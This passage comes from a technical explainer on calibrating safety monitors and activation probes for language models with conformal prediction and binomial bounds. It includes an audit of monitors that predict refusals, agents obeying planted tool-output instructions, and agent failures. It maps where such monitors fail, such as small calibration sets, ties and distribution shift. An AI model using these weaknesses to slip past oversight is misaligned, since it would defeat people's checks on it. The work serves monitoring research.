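A set with both labels means that neither can be ruled out at the chosen error rate. An empty set is an error, because one of the labels must be correct, so empty sets use up part of α. They appear when q is below 0.5, which happens when the probe is usually right and confident. An empty set therefore means that the response has a middling probability, though it may be otherwise ordinary.

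### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent random draws from the same traffic are exchangeable. If the operator fixed the probe and the nonconformity score without using the calibration cases, the n + 1 nonconformity scores are exchangeable too. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states this step as a lemma.

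Suppose there are no ties. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. It is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower, because q is the k-th lowest calibration score. The correct label is therefore in the set with probability

k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only increase the coverage further.

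The proof requires exchangeability, but not an accurate probe or any particular distribution of scores. Exchangeability is easy to violate. If the operator calibrates on 20 responses from each of ten conversations, responses from the same conversation will resemble each other more than they resemble a response from a new conversation. Sampling one response per conversation avoids this problem.

### A separate quantile for violations

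Using one quantile for both classes can fail completely on the rare class. For the medical assistant, labelling every response "compliant" already gives 99.5% coverage. An allowed error rate of 5% is ten times the violation rate, so the classifier could get every violation wrong and still meet it.

The procedure above would probably do almost that. In a random sample of 1,999 responses, about ten are violations, and q at α = 5% is the 1,900th-lowest score. The calibrated probability of "violation" is low even for most actual violations, so their nonconformity scores, 1 − p, are among the 99 above q. If q is 0.8%, a set includes "violation" only when the probe gives it a probability of at least 99.2%.

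The remedy is to calculate a separate quantile for each class from that class's calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates call this class-conditional conformal prediction, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats it as label-conditional coverage. The proof then applies within each class, so on average at least 95% of violations get a prediction set that includes "violation".

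Suppose the operator has 199 violations for calibration. At α = 5%, the rank is

k = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190

Nine of the 199 violations have higher nonconformity scores than the one at rank 190, which means the probe gave them lower probabilities. The cutoff is therefore the tenth-lowest probability. If it is 0.15%, every response with a probability of at least 0.15% gets a prediction set that includes "violation". A new violation has a 190/200 chance of reaching this cutoff, which is exactly 95% if there are no ties.

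Suppose the operator has 1,999 compliant cases. The rank is then 1,900, and the score at that rank might be 0.75%, so the prediction set includes "compliant" for every response with a probability of up to 0.75%. Suppose also that the lower cutoff would flag 20% of compliant responses, while the upper cutoff would flag 5% of compliant responses and 85% of violations. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

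| Set | Probability of violation | Violations | Compliant responses | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | Below 0.15% | 25 | 79,600 | 79,625 |
| Both labels | 0.15% to 0.75% | 50 | 14,925 | 14,975 |
| Violation only | Above 0.75% | 425 | 4,975 | 5,400 |

Coverage is 95% in both classes, but the system abstains on about 15,000 responses a day, and only 8% of the responses it labels as violations actually are violations. The two classes don't need the same α. With α = 0.1% for compliant responses and a probe that detects 40% of violations at that false-alarm rate, the "violation only" group would shrink to about 300 responses, two thirds of them real violations. The number of responses to review would rise to about 20,000.

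As with other thresholds set by rank, Platt scaling would not change prediction sets that use a separate quantile for each class. It could change the sets if both classes shared a single quantile, because 1 − p for violations would then be ranked together with p for compliant responses.

Labelling takes the most effort. At a 0.5% base rate, finding 199 violations by random sampling means reading about 40,000 responses. With ten violations, the lowest possible α is 1/11, or about 9%, and α = 5% requires at least 19. Searching only high-scoring responses means less reading, but it misses the violations that the probe scores low. The cutoff would then be too high, and the plain rank formula would no longer guarantee 95% coverage.

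### What coverage leaves open

The 95% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. With a particular set of 199 violations, the actual coverage of future violations will usually be between about 92% and 98%. An operator who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use needs to set it more strictly, which is possible according to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025).

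Coverage can also be much lower for some kinds of prompt than for others. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each question several times, then used conformal prediction to select a set that should include at least one correct answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a single threshold gave 95.1% coverage overall but only 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, coverage was 80.0% overall and 65.1% in the worse of two groups.

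No method can remove this problem entirely without further assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that guaranteeing coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, requires returning all the labels every time. Ye and colleagues instead let the threshold vary with an estimate of each question's difficulty, which raised coverage in the worst GSM8K group to 88.5%. They attribute the benefit to an exact conformal correction, but a varying threshold without that correction also reached 88.5%, with larger sets, and simply keeping the top-ranked answer reached 86.5%. Most of the improvement in the worst group therefore seems to have other causes.

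The operator can calculate separate quantiles for a few groups known in advance, such as questions about children. Each group then needs at least 19 violations of its own at α = 5%.

Finally, coverage can be higher than the accuracy of the decisions the system makes without abstaining. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, point out that split conformal prediction controls coverage only on average across sets of all sizes. A set with both labels always contains the true label, so sets with one label can be wrong much more often than α. If 10% of the sets have one label and overall coverage is 95%, up to half of those single labels could be wrong.

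A useless probe would come close to this limit. If the nonconformity scores were random noise, drawn separately for each label, then at α = 5% each label would be in the prediction set 95% of the time, so coverage would still be 95%. About 90% of responses would get both labels, and 9.5% would get a single label, which would be wrong half the time.

### Cases that fit neither label

An experiment with probes for truth suggests that abstaining on two-label and empty sets often fails to catch cases unlike those the probe was trained on. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three datasets covered the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The datasets included true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The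 city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model could not have learned to be either true or false.

They trained three kinds of probe on true and false statements only, and added conformal prediction to each. They counted a statement as "neither" whenever its conformal set did not contain exactly one label. The probes still often labeled statements about invented things "true" or "false". The coverage theorem does not rule this out, since no set made up of "true" and "false" can contain the right label for such a statement.

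Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a probe that had "neither" as a third class, read every token and used conformal prediction, and it did much better. Conformal prediction was probably not the main reason, because a simpler three-class probe without it did about as well when both read only the last token. If the medical assistant's operator wants to recognise responses that the dose rule doesn't clearly cover, labelled examples of them are likely to help more than adding a conformal layer to a two-label probe.

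### Forecasting what a model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used abstention to decide when a probe could replace a model's full response. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, usually from layer 18 of 32, to predict what the model would eventually do. If a probe's confidence was high enough, the system used its prediction. Otherwise, the model responded as usual.

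The main test covered 27 text-classification datasets, with the model writing out its reasoning before answering. Using the probe's prediction whenever it was confident reduced the computation spent generating text by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on the dataset where it helped least. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points and rose slightly on average. It could rise because the model often got the answer wrong anyway on questions where the probe mispredicted it.

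Ashok and May also used the method to give early warning of other behaviour. The table shows how often the probes were confident enough to make a prediction and how often those predictions matched what the model did.

| Behaviour to predict | Share of prompts with a confident prediction | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and benign requests | 83% | Over 90% |
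| Declining to answer, SelfAware questions | 44% | Over 90% |
| Declining to answer, KnownUnknown questions | Over 15% | Over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format, three datasets | Over 8% on two, none on the third | At least 84% |

The WildJailbreak result shows that probes can often predict whether a model will refuse before it generates any output. Ashok and May compared these predictions with the model's behaviour, not with a judgment of the request, so the result doesn't show that the model's decision was right. The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and they were somewhat less accurate when the model's output was longer.

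When violations are rare, 90% agreement is also too low a target, because a probe that always predicted "compliant" would easily exceed it. Ashok and May's rule would then accept all of that probe's predictions, and the system would never raise an alarm.

### The guarantee behind the 90%

Ashok and May say their probes predict only when there is a provable guarantee on the error. They cite the coverage theorem and give the usual quantile formula, but instead set the threshold to the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of accepted validation predictions are correct.

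This rule targets the accuracy of accepted predictions, which is what an operator usually wants, but the coverage theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy. The rule also ignores sampling error. If exactly 90% of the accepted validation predictions are correct, the true rate could easily be 88%. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes makes this worse, because it favours thresholds that passed by luck. In one JSON test, agreement was 84%, below the 90% target. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because none applies to this rule.

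In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often such a rule exceeds its error limit. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the error rate among accepted cases exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. With a 10% limit, which corresponds to Ashok and May's target, it did so in 9%, 63% or 58% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

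These figures measure how often the limit was exceeded, not by how much, and the excess can be small. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that a rule of this kind meets its target on average, apart from a margin that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. In a test on ImageNet images with 1,000 calibration cases, he estimated the margin at 0.006, and accuracy was just below the 90% target. The margin applies to a loss averaged over all cases, so it has to be divided by the share of cases accepted to get the margin for the error rate among accepted cases. If the system accepts one case in ten, a margin of 0.006 becomes 0.06.

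Ashok and May's results are therefore probably close to what they intended on large datasets where the probe accepted many cases. The 90% figure is less reliable where the probe accepted few cases, as with JSON errors or with forecasts of whether the model would be confident in its answer, where the probes typically made predictions for about 4% of cases.

### Limiting errors among accepted cases

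Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases. Work on selective risk often uses "coverage" to mean the share of cases accepted, which differs from its meaning in conformal prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm that searches for a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general method, which would supply the guarantee that Ashok and May's rule lacks.

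The operator chooses a limit α on the selective risk and a probability δ of failing to meet it, and lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. The procedure then tests them in order, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Count the m calibration cases that the threshold accepts and the e errors among them.
2. Calculate the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in m cases if the true error rate were exactly α. This is a binomial probability.
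3. If it is at most δ, approve the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop, and use the last approved threshold.

The procedure can't approve any threshold whose true error rate is above α without first approving the strictest such threshold, and the binomial test approves that one with probability at most δ. The selective risk of the final threshold is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the calibration cases are independent draws from the traffic the system will face.

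The table compares the two rules for a limit of 10% and δ = 5%.

| Accepted calibration cases | Most errors allowed, Ashok and May's rule | Most errors allowed, binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 200 | 20 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 84 |

The first threshold must accept at least 29 cases, because a threshold that accepts fewer cannot pass even with no errors. On ImageNet, with δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

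Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids a heavy correction for testing many of them. Zhou and Wang instead treated every calibration score as a candidate threshold and divided δ among all 200. With δ = 10%, they needed 73 error-free accepted cases for a limit of 10% and 149 for a limit of 5%. Testing in a fixed order would require 22 and 45.

A guarantee usually means accepting fewer cases. In the simulation where 10% of cases were errors, Zhou and Wang's corrected rule never exceeded a limit of 10%, but it accepted 55% of cases, compared with 98% for the uncorrected rule. When 30% or more were errors, the corrected rule accepted nothing at that limit. If no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports "not certified", accepts no cases and records the error rate as undefined instead of zero.

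The medical assistant's operator should set a separate error limit for each type of automatic decision, because compliant responses would again dominate an overall error rate. For example, the operator might require that at most 0.1% of automatically released responses are violations. With δ = 5%, a threshold that releases 10,000 of the calibration responses passes if at most four of them are violations. In the earlier example, 25 of the 79,625 responses labelled only "compliant" were violations, or about three in 10,000. A threshold with that violation rate would pass about four times in five.

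## Setting a threshold that limits false alarms with stated confidence

An operator with a limit on false alarms can set a threshold using compliant cases alone. But the calibration set is only a sample, so the threshold may be too low or too high, and any guarantee that false alarms will stay within the limit has to allow for that error.

An average guarantee keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. A 95% guarantee is stronger because it requires at least 95% of those calibration sets to produce a threshold that stays within budget. With 199 compliant cases and a 5% budget, the operator can set the threshold at the 10th-largest score under the average guarantee, but must raise it to the 5th-largest score under the 95% guarantee.

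The average guarantee suits a company that calibrates separately for hundreds of customers and cares about the total number of false alarms. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months depends on a single calibration set, so it usually needs the 95% guarantee.

### The false-alarm rate behind a ranked score

Suppose the operator has m independent compliant units and raises an alarm when a new score is strictly above the r-th largest of theirs. To find the true false-alarm rate, replace each calibration score with the share of all compliant traffic that scores higher. If scores are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest share, and this share is the true false-alarm rate q. The r-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers follows a beta distribution:

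q ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

The mean false-alarm rate is r / (m + 1). The average guarantee requires this mean to be at most the budget α, so with m = 199 and α = 5%, r can be at most 10. This gives the same threshold as a conformal quantile computed from compliant cases alone.

For the 95% guarantee, the operator needs the probability that q exceeds α. This happens when fewer than r of the calibration units come from the highest-scoring α of compliant traffic. The number that do has a binomial distribution, so

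P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1

The operator uses the largest r for which the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget is at most 5%. With 199 units and a 5% budget, this probability is 2.7% for r = 5 and 6.4% for r = 6, so the operator uses r = 5. The average guarantee allows r = 10, but the probability of exceeding the budget is then 46%, and the true false-alarm rate is between 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets.

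*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows this gap in practice. It uses a threshold of this kind to detect text that a language model has memorised. One threshold had a certified false-alarm rate of 0.02%, but this was an average over possible control samples, and the true rate was at or below 0.02% for only 63% of them.

Neyman-Pearson classification aims to minimize misses while keeping the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed how to apply the binomial rule to any classifier that outputs a score. They also tested the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose measured false-alarm rate is within the limit. In 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% limit, only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate within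 the limit, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

The 95% guarantee requires a stricter threshold, but the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table shows the rank of the score used as the threshold for a 5% budget.

| Compliant units | Rank, average guarantee | Rank, 95% guarantee | Average true rate with the 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | None | No threshold |
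| 59 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 199 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 499 | 25 | 17 | 3.4% |
| 1,999 | 100 | 84 | 4.2% |

With 1,990 compliant responses and a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate, the medical assistant's operator could set the threshold at the 19th-largest score for the average guarantee or the 13th-largest for the 95% guarantee. The stricter threshold would produce about 650 false alarms a day on average instead of 950, but catch fewer violations.

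### Minimum sample sizes

The strictest threshold this method can offer is the highest calibration score, where r = 1. The probability that its false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^m, so a 95% guarantee requires

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Minimum units, average guarantee | Minimum units, 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
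| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues also give a minimum of 59 units for a 5% budget, but they swap two other minimums. The correct figures are 29 units for a 10% budget with 95% confidence and 45 units for a 5% budget with 90% confidence.

With only the minimum number of units, a single case sets the threshold, and that case could be a violation that annotators overlooked. A larger calibration set makes the threshold less sensitive to one wrong label.

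The minimum is a number of independent units. The guarantee that holds on average needs only exchangeability, but the beta distribution requires independent draws from the traffic the system will face. If an alarm closes a conversation, the operator needs 2,995 compliant conversations for a 0.1% false-alarm limit, or about 30,000 responses at ten per conversation.

The same calculation can limit missed violations if the operator swaps the two classes. With ten violations, the operator could set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one and be 95% confident of missing at most 26% of future violations. Limiting misses to 5% with the same confidence would take 59 violations.

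*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes an alternative based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. This method adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) to the measured false-alarm rate, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The margin covers every possible threshold at once, but it is wide. With δ = 5%, the operator would need at least 738 compliant units to certify a 5% false-alarm budget, instead of 59.

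### Ties

Tied scores can make the beta distribution inexact, in which case *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that it becomes a bound. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the system raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, because cases tied with the threshold never trigger one.

Suppose rounding gives 30 of the 199 compliant units the maximum score of 1. The threshold, which is the 5th-largest score, is then 1, and a system that flags only higher scores flags nothing. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, it flags about 15% of compliant units, three times the budget. The operator can often avoid ties by using raw scores, or can break them by adding a tiny random number to every score.

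Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *PrefixGuard* when they compared monitors that warn when an AI agent is about to fail. The usual scores of two older log-anomaly detectors took so few distinct values that no threshold within the false-alarm budget could raise an alarm, so they had to replace these scores with finer-grained ones.

### Choosing among probes, budgets and groups

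The number of calibration units, the budget and the confidence level fix the rank r before the operator sees any scores. Afterwards the operator can still raise the threshold without weakening the guarantee, because a higher threshold can't increase the false-alarm rate.

Using the calibration set to choose among several probes weakens the guarantee. With 20 probes, each certified with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its false-alarm budget could be much higher than 5%, and the operator might pick that one because it catches more violations. Dividing the 5% failure probability by 20 corrects for this, but roughly doubles the minimum sample, from 59 to 117 units for a 5% budget and from 299 to 597 for a 1% budget. *ShiftGuard* used this correction to cover every combination of scoring method, candidate threshold and calibration size with a single 95% guarantee.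 The correction is unnecessary if the operator chooses the probe on separate data.

The same arithmetic applies to an operator with two budgets, such as 5% for human review and 1% for blocking. If each threshold is set with 95% confidence, both are within budget with at least 90% confidence. Setting each one with 97.5% confidence raises that to at least 95%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of cases, such as questions in a less common language, can keep false alarms within budget in every group. With a 5% budget, each group needs 59 compliant units for its own 95% guarantee. If one 95% guarantee must cover five groups at once, each group needs 90. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on the prioritised error with a fairness condition across protected groups.

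Deploying a threshold only when it looks useful is another form of selection. An operator might certify a threshold and then use it only if it catches at least 80% of known violations. Lower thresholds catch more, so calibration sets that produce a threshold that is too low are more likely to pass this check. If one calibration set in four passes, a 5% chance of exceeding the false-alarm limit before the check could become as high as 20% (5% / 25%) for a deployed threshold.

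*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows this problem in a related guarantee, which limits errors among the answers a system accepts. In one simulation with 78 calibration problems, the method produced a threshold for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the error limit. The guarantee still held because it allowed failures for up to 10% of all calibration sets. The medical assistant's operator can protect against this by remeasuring the false-alarm rate on new compliant responses, which are easy to collect.

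### Losses other than false alarms

Some errors are a matter of degree. If the medical assistant removes individual sentences that score above a threshold instead of withholding the whole response, the operator might want to limit the share of a violating response's dose sentences that remain. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the average guarantee to losses of this kind.

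For each of n violating calibration responses, the operator calculates the share of dose sentences left in at a given threshold. If S is the sum of these shares, the operator chooses the highest threshold at which

(S + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on a new response. With 199 violating responses and a limit of 10%, S can be at most 19.

To see why this works, suppose the operator also knew the new response's loss and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 responses was at most α. Because the responses are exchangeable, the new one's expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The operator doesn't know the new response's loss, so they substitute the worst case. This substitution can lower the threshold but never raise it, and a lower threshold removes more sentences, which can't increase the loss.

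False alarms are a special case in which each loss is 0 or 1. With 199 compliant units and a 5% budget, the rule allows nine calibration alarms, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5%. The threshold is therefore again the 10th-largest score.

The guarantee holds only on average. In a test on images of intestinal polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images and aimed to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

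The proof also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The share of alarms that are false does not meet this condition, because raising a threshold can remove more true alarms than false ones. Without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One remedy replaces each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the original loss almost meets the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with taking the same maximum over the average loss curve, which gives a lower curve but omits the finite-sample adjustment.

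For a 95% guarantee on a graded loss, the operator can use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, as in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al.), which works for any loss between 0 and 1. The binomial formula doesn't apply to graded losses. For false alarms, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is slightly stricter than necessary. With 199 units and a 5% budget, it allows three calibration alarms, while the binomial formula allows four.

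### Both guarantees on working monitors

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two guarantees on monitors that check a language model's output as it is generated. They tested false-alarm limits from 5% to 50% on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Both guarantees held. On the mathematics problems, monitors using the average guarantee detected more errors, as expected from its looser threshold.

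Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. A monitor trained to judge harmfulness token by token caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset, while Llama Guard, a general moderation model, caught less than 80% in another. On mathematics problems with a 30% budget, a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

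Huang and colleagues used the average guarantee with a 10% false-alarm budget on four collections of agent tasks. On one of them, τ²-Bench, they trained monitors for six warning periods with three random seeds each, and all 18 exceeded the budget on test data. The average false-alarm rate for each warning period ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%. Because the monitors shared one split of the data, these results are weaker evidence against the guarantee than 18 independent failures would be. A single unlucky calibration set could have affected all of them, as could a difference between the calibration and test runs.

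### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud applied the 95% guarantee to activation monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The audit covers four prediction tasks:

- recognising high-stakes inputs, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request
- predicting whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker planted in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark
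- predicting whether a browser agent will fail at a task, using ST-WebAgentBench

For each task, Gao compared three monitors. One read activations, one used only visible information, mainly text, and one combined the two. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs used word patterns. For the other tasks, it also used forecasts from Qwen-14B, a language model that read the same text. Gao used separate calibration data to set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10%.

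The table shows the certified thresholds for the activation monitors. The certified limit is the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the calibration data at 95% confidence.

| Task | Compliant units | Budget | Rank of threshold | Certified limit | False-alarm rate on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 5% | 1 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 10% | 3 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
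| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 12 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 28 | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2 | 4.7% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5 | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | None | None | No threshold |

The next table compares detection rates for the three kinds of monitor.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
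| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
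| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Both | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text monitor increased detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). The refusal comparison, if anything, understates the benefit of activations, because the text monitor had a higher false alarm rate on the test data than the combined monitor (4.7% compared with 2.4%). On AgentDojo, activations did not help.

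### Why a high AUROC can go with no detections

Gao also tested an AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% budget it detected only four.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss every violation at a small false-alarm budget, because AUROC covers the whole range of scores, while the threshold for a small budget depends only on the highest-scoring compliant cases. Suppose 8% of compliant cases score above every violation and the other 92% score below every violation, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A threshold that flags only 5% of compliant cases lies above every violation, so it detects no violations. A threshold that flags 8% would catch all of them.

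Part of the gap between the two AgentDojo figures may also come from their different units. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but counted detections over cases of ten attempts each, where the highest-scoring safe attempt determines whether there is a false alarm.

AUROC can fall while detection improves. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so training for a narrow range of false-alarm rates does not reliably improve detection.

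### Three questions for a failed threshold

Gao diagnoses failures with three questions, and each one points to a different remedy.

The ST-WebAgentBench calibration data could not certify a threshold, because they included only 23 compliant units and a 10% false-alarm budget requires at least 29. The system therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero was not a success. The remedy is to collect more compliant units.

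With a certified threshold, no monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both false-alarm budgets. For refusals at the 5% budget, the main cause was overlap between the two classes' scores, since even an uncertified threshold detected only 75%. More calibration data would help little there, and the operator would need a better probe.

The small calibration set probably explains part of the shortfall for high-stakes inputs. With only 69 compliant units, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest calibration score, and the combined monitor's false-alarm rate on the test data was only 0.7%. Its threshold for the 10% budget produced 2.3% false alarms and detected 74%. With more compliant units, the operator could probably have certified a threshold similar to that one for the 5% budget. The 64% detection rate therefore understates how much this monitor can detect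 at a 5% false-alarm rate.

On AgentDojo, the activation monitor's threshold, set for a 10% false-alarm budget, flagged 14 of 75 compliant test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, even after accounting for chance variation in the calibration set. The two sets therefore probably differed, in which case more calibration data of the same kind would not have helped.

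With only ten known violations, the medical assistant's operator can't easily tell whether a threshold catches enough of them. If a threshold catches seven of the ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Limits of the audit

The audit doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in general, because its four tasks are not a random sample. Gao had seen earlier results for two of them, high-stakes inputs and refusals. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests were planned in advance, but each used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model and had fewer test cases than Gao required. AgentDojo had 38 cases with an unsafe attempt instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 compliant test units instead of 29.

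The AgentDojo test also covered only one type of attack. At the 5% budget, every detection was in the group of tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% in that group, compared with 2.7% overall.

The Qwen-14B forecasts need far more computation than a probe, so the comparison between text and activations does not establish which is more worthwhile to use. Gao also did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking tasks. The 80% requirement was chosen for the audit, and a monitor that failed it could still be worth running if a missed violation does serious harm and a review takes little effort.

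## Using thresholds to escalate, block or steer

The right threshold depends on the action an alarm triggers. Under the earlier decision rule, the threshold is a / (a + b), where a is the loss the action adds when the response is compliant and b is the loss it prevents when the response is a violation, both compared with releasing the response.

The table gives hypothetical figures for the medical assistant. The unit of cost is one wrongly withheld answer, and releasing a violation costs 50.

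| Action | Extra cost if compliant | Saving if a violation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a larger classifier | 0.03 | 44.99 | 0.07% |
| Rewrite without doses | 0.05 | 40 | 0.12% |
| Withhold the response | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Suspend the user's account | 500 | 50 | 91% |

In the first row, running the larger classifier costs 0.01. It catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly withholds 2% of the compliant responses. In the second row, rewriting fixes 80% of violations and spoils 5% of compliant responses.

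### A cascade with two thresholds

The table compares each action only with releasing the response. An operator who can release, escalate or withhold should choose whichever has the lowest expected cost. For a response with probability p of being a violation, releasing costs 50p, withholding costs 1 − p, and escalating costs 0.03 + 4.98p. The best policy is therefore to release below 0.07%, escalate from 0.07% to 16%, and withhold above 16%. The threshold for withholding rises from 2.0% to 16% because escalating has a lower expected cost than withholding between those values.

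This is a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a more expensive classifier decides the rest. A probe that only escalates can afford many more false alarms than one that blocks, because the larger classifier clears most of them. Consider the loose threshold from the earlier comparison, which flags 5% of compliant responses and 85% of violations. If every flagged response goes to the larger classifier, a day's traffic looks like this:

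| | Violations | Compliant responses |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 500 | 99,500 |
| Escalated by the probe | 425 | 4,975 |
| Withheld by the larger classifier | about 380 | about 100 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the cascade's detection rate is about 77%, compared with 40% for the probe alone. The larger classifier processes 5.4% of the traffic.

These figures assume that the larger classifier is as accurate on escalated responses as on others. It may be less accurate, because compliant responses that the probe flags often resemble violations. The operator should therefore measure the larger classifier's error rates on escalated responses. The larger classifier also can't catch the 75 violations that the probe doesn't escalate, so the escalation threshold should depend mainly on the probe's detection rate.

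A false-alarm budget applies to the cascade as a whole. To certify it, the operator can fix the escalation threshold, give every unescalated response the lowest possible final score, and give every escalated response the larger classifier's score. The operator can then apply the single-probe ranking method to these final scores. Certifying a 0.1% budget with 95% confidence still takes 2,995 compliant responses, but the larger classifier scores only the roughly 150 that are escalated.

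### Google DeepMind's search for the best pair

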